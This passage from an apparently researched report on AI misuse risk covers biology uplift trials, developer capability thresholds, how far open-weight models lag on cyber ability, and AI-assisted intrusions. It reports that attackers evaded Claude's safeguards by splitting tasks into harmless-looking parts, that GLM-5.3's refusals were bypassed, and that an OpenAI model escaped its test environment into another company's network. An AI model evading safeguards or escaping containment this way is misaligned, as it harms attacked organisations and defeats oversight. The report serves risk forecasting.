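Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. This result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions about it. But results on individual tasks leaned toward the AI group, which was ahead on four of five, according to Active Site's own summary. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

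After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with slight harm or a much larger benefit. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it would normally deserve less trust than the main result, but the main result is very imprecise.

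#### What the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer did. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. With about 76 people in each group, the true success rate with AI would have to be roughly 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. AI could therefore have doubled the number of successful novices without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would mean a success rate of about 12%.

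A doubling would matter a great deal to a security agency. The trial does make it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks.

Other features of the design made the work easier or harder than a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while an attacker might take a year.

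### Why the laboratory gains were small

#### Skills that are hard to write down

The traditional explanation for the weaker bench results is tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares learning biology to learning plumbing or surgery, where people watch someone experienced and then fail repeatedly under that person's supervision. A model that can recite a protocol perfectly doesn't provide this training. The trial offers some support for this explanation, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique done helped more than reading about it.

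But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and a practised eye. More than half of the participants without AI also managed it, which the researchers had not expected. AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA, although that task begins with a choice made entirely at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that choice for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right pieces of DNA. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given wrong advice. Only 29 made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success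 rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, about double what the original count implied.

This weakens the case for tacit knowledge as the main obstacle, but less than it first seems to. People who made the right choice were probably more careful than the rest, so the others might not have succeeded 41% of the time even with better advice. Virus production was a separate obstacle, which only 18% of the AI group overcame. Even perfect advice on assembling DNA therefore could not have raised completion of all three core tasks above 18%, which is still below the 22% that the trial could reliably detect.

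#### Beginners using AI badly

Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, though it might have spotted problems they had missed. The group's training in using AI lasted four hours. Someone with a strong motive and plenty of time might get much more out of the same model. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better without their users also suggests that users were not getting all the help the models could give.

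However, people who used AI more heavily in the laboratory, or uploaded more pictures to it, were not measurably more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less confident that it was useful, while those who were not allowed to use it became more confident. If using AI better would improve results, that probably means asking better questions, which requires some of the knowledge beginners lack.

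#### Models since superseded

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and by December 2026 the tools its participants used are well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and that they handle poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Nobody has published a new trial of comparable size, so this remains a prediction, though a well-founded one for the parts of the work that a person can do at a computer.

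Newer models still have trouble with judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, hid what the scientists had done next, and asked AI agents to choose. In September 2026 the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The scoring is a little harsh because it treats the laboratory's actual choice as correct, when another experiment might have served just as well.

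Working scientists report a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI widely but get less help from it in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in November 2026 to measure this weakness directly. The tasks use ambiguous images and raw data from failed experiments instead of the tidy charts in scientific papers.

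The delay is partly organisational. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than some written tests, but took four people more than a year of full-time work. The co-author writing for METR proposes running one every six months. Until someone does, trial results will apply only to models that people have stopped using, and forecasters who wait for a positive result will learn of a new ability late.

#### Novices as the wrong people to study

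Complete beginners may also be the last group to benefit. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers, while experts from a neighbouring field could use AI to fill particular gaps. Among the best-known biological attackers, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an army researcher. If so, people with partial training could reach a dangerous level while trials with novices still show no benefit from AI.

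Novices, however, vastly outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without relevant training and 100,000 trained biologists, and that the same tiny fraction of each group wants to cause mass harm. A biologist's chance of success would have to be a thousand times a novice's for the two groups to be equally dangerous. A small rise in what novices can do could then matter more than a large rise among experts. Which group the trials should study depends on whether the concern is how soon anyone could succeed or the total risk over several years. For a two-to-three-year forecast, people with some training seem the better choice, and laboratory evidence on them is missing.

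### Developers' trials with biologists

Developers have moved in that direction, but with written tests rather than lab work. Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, describe trials in which PhD-level biologists write a detailed protocol for recovering a virus, with or without AI. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. In early 2026, biologists with Mythos Preview earned 64% of available marks, compared with 37% for the internet group.

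Graders also counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the protocol fail. Notes on the Mythos Preview card in hugobowne's *RSP Evaluations* give an average of 4.3 with that model, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 despite being newer, so a difference of one failure may be little more than noise. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol. Judging by the marks, AI makes experts' plans much better, but the critical failures mean the plans still wouldn't work. A working protocol can't contain any critical failures, so a drop from 5.6 to 4.3 in about five months is moderate progress, and it would be rash to predict from two noisy points when the count will reach zero.

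In November 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having expert teams use it on research problems that stand in for weapons work, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model excellent at reviewing literature and running calculations but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

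In most of these trials the comparison group has only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison with another AI model instead. Before releasing Beam, the company had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus and tested whether Beam helped them more than Kimi K3, which was already available. Outside specialists helped design the marking scheme, and the exercise involved no laboratory work. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release a model because it measures how much the release would add to the help people can already get. It cannot show that the existing level of help is safe, because a new model could add nothing to an old one that was already dangerous.

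### What "cannot rule out" is worth

In May 2025, Anthropic decided for the first time that one of its models, Claude Opus 4, might have reached a biological capability threshold. It applied stricter safeguards, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes as a precaution. Because of better test results, the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning the ability to help a novice create a known threat, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

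Such a decision provides evidence only as strong as the test the model passed. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would certainly pass. If half of all harmless models would also pass, a pass raises the chance to only 18%. If one harmless model in twenty would pass, it rises to 69%. Written biology tests now look more like the test that half of harmless models would pass, since models score well on them while novices who use the models gain little at the bench.

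A decision of this kind marks the date when a developer could no longer be sure that the ability was missing. The ability itself may arrive later, perhaps by years. People who say that May 2025 fulfilled the 2023 warning are treating an ability that the developer couldn't rule out as one that already exists. Sceptics make the opposite mistake if they treat the lack of proof as a finding of safety, because a cautious company will, and should, act before proof is available.

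Anthropic's wording became firmer during 2026. It now uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed each of these models above the first threshold and below the second:

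| Model | Anthropic's wording or reservation |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not reaching CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | "Treated" as having CB-1 capabilities |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as having CB-1 capabilities |
| Mythos 5.1 | "Judged" to have CB-1 capabilities; CB-2 excluded "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | CB-2 not reached |

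Anthropic wrote that it treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which may be a precaution, and that it judges Mythos 5.1 to have them. The latter judgement is close to Amodei's 2023 prediction, though "meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than supplying every missing step. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgements rest on written work, on expert opinion and on tests that the company has not fully described, and no published laboratory trial supports them.

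The higher threshold is the vaguer of the two. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that such tests would catch a sudden improvement in advance. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, says the company depends on tests that need a lot of expert labour. Its reviewers could find no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a changed definition of the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements from before and after that month may not be fully comparable.

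Anthropic's product decisions are consistent with taking the lower threshold seriously. It sells the same underlying model in two versions: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to anyone, and Mythos, which biomedical organisations must apply to use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable blocks most biology research tasks, though early testing showed about 40% fewer blocks than with the previous version (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The business lost to these restrictions, like the cost of running the filters, makes a pure publicity motive less likely.

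### Chemical and nuclear misuse

Much less is public about the other weapons that Amodei named in 2023. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about twelve pages on biology, while the sections on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks both fit on a single page. The card for Opus 4.6 has the same layout. CB-1 and CB-2 cover chemical and biological weapons together, so a reader cannot tell whether a model reached a threshold because of its chemistry or its biology. The large uplift trials all concern biology. Testing models on nuclear topics also touches on classified information, which limits what a company may publish. Forecast dates for AI-enabled chemical or nuclear weapons therefore rest mostly on a loose analogy with biology, which involves different materials, equipment and skills.

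## Spread and use in the world: open models, software flaws and attacks

Tests can show when a model gains an ability. That ability usually becomes available without safeguards later, when an open-weight model reaches the same level. Several groups have measured this delay for cyber operations, and there have been enough real break-ins to compare with the test results. There is much less evidence of either kind for biology.

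### How long open models take to catch up

The most careful measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI paired each open-weight model with the closed model that had the most similar results and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

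The gap was larger on long attacks. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at cyber work even when new. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

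AISI has few ranges, so it gives the longer lag less weight. It also can't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't stay on track through a long project. If the second explanation is right, ordinary improvements in agents would close the gap without further training in hacking.

Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Repeated attempts can make up for some unreliability, but not for a step the model can never do.

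#### The wide gap for Kimi K3

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, also from July, makes the lag look much longer. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for each stage, from making the program crash to taking control of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores as 76.2% for the leading US models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models reached the final stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. (With no success in 41 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%.)

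Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the model's one complete run of The Last Ones that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it network access. Many small organisations' systems would fit that description.

The gap may have come from the training data. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, of training its model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such work. If so, the filters slow the spread of hacking skill as well as direct misuse. But the explanation may hold only for Moonshot, because CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose general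 ability was similar to that of a model from December 2025 and whose cyber ability was similar to that of one from February 2026.

#### Lags on general ability

The lag between closed and open models is easier to measure on general tests than on tests of dangerous capabilities, but the first may not be a reliable guide to the second. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long before each major open release a public closed model had first reached the same score. The lag did not narrow steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

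A model's overall lag behind the frontier is also a poor guide to its cyber ability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind overall, but ExploitBench results suggest it was much further behind at attacking software. DeepSeek V4 lagged less on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, where it was five months behind, than it did overall, where CAISI put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

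The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between. The lag grows by one day every day until the next strong open model comes out, then drops. Two valid estimates can therefore differ by months if one counts to the release date and the other to today.

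### An ability from April 2026

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever recorded. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they should have reached the same level between August and November. AISI warned in July that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, so their progress is a fair test of the estimate on a case not used to produce it.

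| Measure | Closed models, April 2026 | Best open-weight result since | Did it arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, the first to do so | Kimi K3, July: 1 attempt in 10 | Early, but unreliably |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3, August: 50 of 410 attempts | On time |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GPT-5.5: 162; Mythos Preview: 165 | GLM-5.3: 160 | Not quite, as of late October |

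The main evidence is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai presented on 14 August without releasing the weights. Z.ai said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more hardening. The weights have been public since 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), between four and five months after Mythos Preview.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and judged that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete attacks on software without help. Their ExploitBench counts, reported by Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, differ by six successes in 410 attempts, which could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed on all of them. A smaller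 version of the model built a working attack from known flaws in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people think open ones are dangerous. But the comparison doesn't flatter its own product, and CAISI separately found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber work. Z.ai's own numbers are consistent with this. Cornelißen lists GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score as 54.4, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, and the two governments published the same score for the older model. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but still behind both at exploiting them.

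Epoch AI's result is a little less favourable to the rule. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 just below GPT-5.5 and above GPT-5.4, which came out in March, but caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses these scores to derive a longer lag than AISI's, but that lag includes about two months after Z.ai published the weights. The lag is 4 to 5 months if counted to the release date, as AISI counts it.

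So the rule worked well, at least for building exploits. But closed models had improved in the meantime. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 171 on Epoch's index in October. In the July assessment, the leading US models took full control on about half of the ExploitBench flaws, compared with 14% of attempts for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. The set-ups may differ, but if the comparison is roughly fair, an open model can match the best model from April on schedule and still be far behind the models that defenders use.

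The rule also gives a prediction that can be tested soon. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was one of the two models that broke into Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as its hardest range. If the rule holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same between January and April 2027, probably towards the end of that period because open models lag further on long attacks.

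#### What developers can do about the lag

The lag depends partly on what a few companies decide to publish. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. In the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restriction, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The restriction doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, although the new model still did better than its predecessor. Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power could try to train the ability back in.

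Governments may also intervene. In October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, with limits on tools that help find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was also considering rules for open models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a strict Chinese rule could lengthen the lag more than anything Washington does, though it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

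Built-in refusals offer little protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a lone attacker. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, though anyone can rent a larger machine.

Weak safeguards sometimes help defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the leading US models refused to help.

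### Break-ins in which AI did much of the work

Attackers have already used closed AI models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state group. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the AI's share of the work at 80% to 90%, and people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions. The attackers used a commercial Claude model with its safeguards on and got round them by splitting the job into parts that looked harmless.

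Of the four dates set out earlier, use therefore came before unrestricted access. A forecast that assumes attacks will begin only once an open model is capable enough will put them too late.

| Reported | Target | Scale | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Hospitals, emergency services and others | At least 17 organisations | A criminal directed an agent |
| November 2025 | Companies and government agencies | About 30 targets, few successes | Approved key decisions |
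| July 2026 | Hugging Face | One company | Nobody ordered the attack |
| August 2026 | Government bodies in one Asian country | Several organisations | Little, reportedly |
| November 2026 | European Commission | Several applications offline, most restored within four weeks | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | UK welfare and pensions department | Some services offline | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Canadian government | One export-permit system shut for days; other activity over several weeks | Not disclosed |

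The two cases from summer 2026 come from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and it argues in the same document for more spending on automated attack and defence. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, found unknown flaws and entered another company's live network. Booz Allen describes a completed intrusion, but The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face fended off the attack with some effort. There was no human attacker, so the incident is evidence of what a model can do on a real network but weak evidence of how criminals behave. The August case, which Booz Allen attributes to suspected Chinese government hackers, is a second-hand report with few details.

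The autumn attacks did the most visible damage, but the evidence that they used AI is the thinnest. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, attributed a breach discovered on 25 November to "malicious cyber threats using AI-enabled tools". The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI tools for the attack on the welfare and pensions department. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that neither government has shown how the attackers used AI. Governments have some reason to blame a breach on a powerful new technology, since that is less embarrassing than admitting they left a server unpatched. Burnham also wants AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency.

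According to Canada's own description, many of the techniques and flaws were already well known, and AI helped the attackers find and use them more quickly. This supports the view that AI has so far made attacks faster and more numerous but has not created new kinds of attack. The difference between faster attacks and new ones may not matter much to a public body that takes weeks to install updates.

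None of these reports shows that the attackers would have failed without AI. The 2025 criminal case probably comes closest, because one person attacked 17 organisations, which used to take a team. But nobody has compared the attackers' results with and without AI, and that comparison can't be made for real attacks.

The record of AI-enabled attacks is also likely to become less complete. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaigns because the attackers were its customers. When an attacker runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine, no supplier reads the logs. The victim sees only the intrusion, which may look like the work of a busy human team. If attackers move to open models, documented cases could fall even as attacks increase.

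### More flaws found, few of them fixed

Counts of software flaws provide a larger sample than a list of incidents. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

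The steady 1.4% suggests that exploitation doubled along with discovery, since 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700 exploited flaws and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. If attackers had kept exploiting the same number, the share would have fallen by half. The steady share therefore doesn't prove that AI has merely filled the databases with flaws nobody wants. The figures also can't show that AI caused both increases. Security firms may have become better at noticing attacks, and a flaw counts the same whether an attacker used it once or against ten thousand companies.

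Defenders used their head start mostly to find flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In November, VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of such flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed more than two months after GLM-5.3 became available to everyone.

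The 4% may be too low, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. It is also a poor guide to large companies. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Too few people are available to check and repair software that volunteers or small teams maintain, and their backlog grows as flaws become easier to find.

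Publishing a fix creates a danger because open-source projects usually put the corrected code online before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Skilled people have always been able to do this, but at that price a project can no longer count on attackers being too busy, so the days between correction and update become a risk for ordinary users.

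On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights the next day. By the time the letter appeared, almost no time was left to strengthen defences against the AI abilities of April 2026, though there was still time to do so against those of the newer closed models.

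### Claims about secret systems and secret findings

Some of the most alarming evidence is also the hardest to check. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave an account of Mythos and classified systems that others soon doubted. Nobody outside government can verify it because the systems are secret. Its significance depends on where the model started. Breaking into a classified network from the internet would be extraordinary. Finding flaws from inside, in an authorised test with no one trying to stop the model, would be close to what models had already done on AISI's ranges. Until someone with access says which it was, the account should change forecasts very little.

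The cryptography findings of December 2026 have better support, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that made them, have confirmed that the findings exist. Both companies had told the US government that their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause such research and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

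According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and saw no immediate threat to the public. They may well be right about the threat, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing which methods are affected and how much computing an attack would take.

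Unlike a flaw in a browser, a weakness in a cipher can affect thousands of products at once, and replacing the cipher everywhere takes years. Someone can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, when the attack becomes practical. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet may therefore still harm people who use the cipher today.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The cryptography announcements prompted Raschka to work out how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the releases Raschka examined, the lag was 64 to 175 days. If an open model took that long to match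 the models that found the weaknesses, it could do so between February and late May 2027. This is a rough guess and probably too early, since Raschka counts from a closed model's public release and the companies may have used unreleased models. But replacing a widely used cipher takes far longer than 175 days.

### What the absence of a biological attack proves

There appears to be no public record of an AI-assisted attempt to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. The closest case is that of the scientists Anthropic said it had blocked, whose intentions are unknown. The lack of recorded attempts can't be explained by attackers ignoring AI, because people who plan violence do consult chatbots. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a truck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning.

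It is natural to take about three years without an attempt as a sign that the warnings were exaggerated. The arithmetic gives little support to that. Suppose attempts happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then

P(none) = e^(−rt)

The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no recorded attempts. With t = 3 years, e^(−3r) = 0.05, so r is 3.0 divided by 3, or almost exactly one attempt a year. Three years with no recorded attempts make a rate well above that implausible but provide very little evidence about lower rates.

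| True average rate of attempts | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 97% |
| One in 10 years | 74% |
| One in 3 years | 37% |
| One a year | 5% |

Someone who thought in 2023 that rates of one attempt a decade and one a century were equally likely should, after three years without an attempt, put 57% on the lower rate instead of 50%. It would take 30 years without an attempt to bring the upper bound down to one a decade.

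Even this upper bound is too low, because it treats all three years alike. The models of 2023 could supply only some of the steps, so the early years are weak evidence about the danger from later models. A fairer count would start when people could first get a capable model without safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the hazardous tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of biological help. If the lag in biology has been similar all along, open models matched it around the end of 2025. That leaves about one year of relevant experience, which raises the upper bound to three attempts a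 year.

Some attempts also stay hidden. A person who fails to grow a culture in a garage may never be noticed, and a security service that stops a plot may not disclose how the plotters worked. If only half of all attempts become known, the upper bound doubles again.

The same weakness makes the record poor evidence that danger has grown. Serious attempts at biological mass murder were rare before AI, perhaps a handful in 40 years, or roughly one a decade. At that rate, there would be a 74% chance of no attempt in three years, and if AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 55%. Three years without an attempt are therefore likely in either case, and are only weak evidence about whether AI has raised the rate.

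Early warning signs would be more informative than attacks because they are more common. Companies that make DNA could report how often they turn away suspicious orders, and AI developers could report how many accounts they block over biology and what share of users that is. Anthropic's report of blocked scientists is a start, but outsiders can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many people were screened.

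## What forecasters predicted and how they did

Governments and developers ask people to estimate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack because nobody can calculate it from past attacks. The same kinds of people have also made forecasts that can now be checked, and their record gives some idea of how far to trust their estimates.

### Asking and scoring

Researchers call the formal methods "expert elicitation". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, defines this as extracting and combining expert judgements to produce probabilities and quantify their uncertainty. The organiser writes a question that will have a clear answer on a stated date. Each participant gives a probability, usually with reasons, and the organiser reports the median because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds. Between rounds,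 they read one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

Many studies compare specialists with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The tournament's questions were about geopolitics, so the skill would not necessarily carry over to AI.

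Forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average over many questions is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Scoring works badly for forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. After a year without a catastrophe, both have almost perfect scores, and the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.012. Reaching a factor of 20 would take nearly 250 such years. The forecasts that matter most will therefore probably never get a meaningful score, and the only check on them is how the same kinds of people did on questions that are resolved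 sooner.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent Delphi study, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

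#### Why ask "if"

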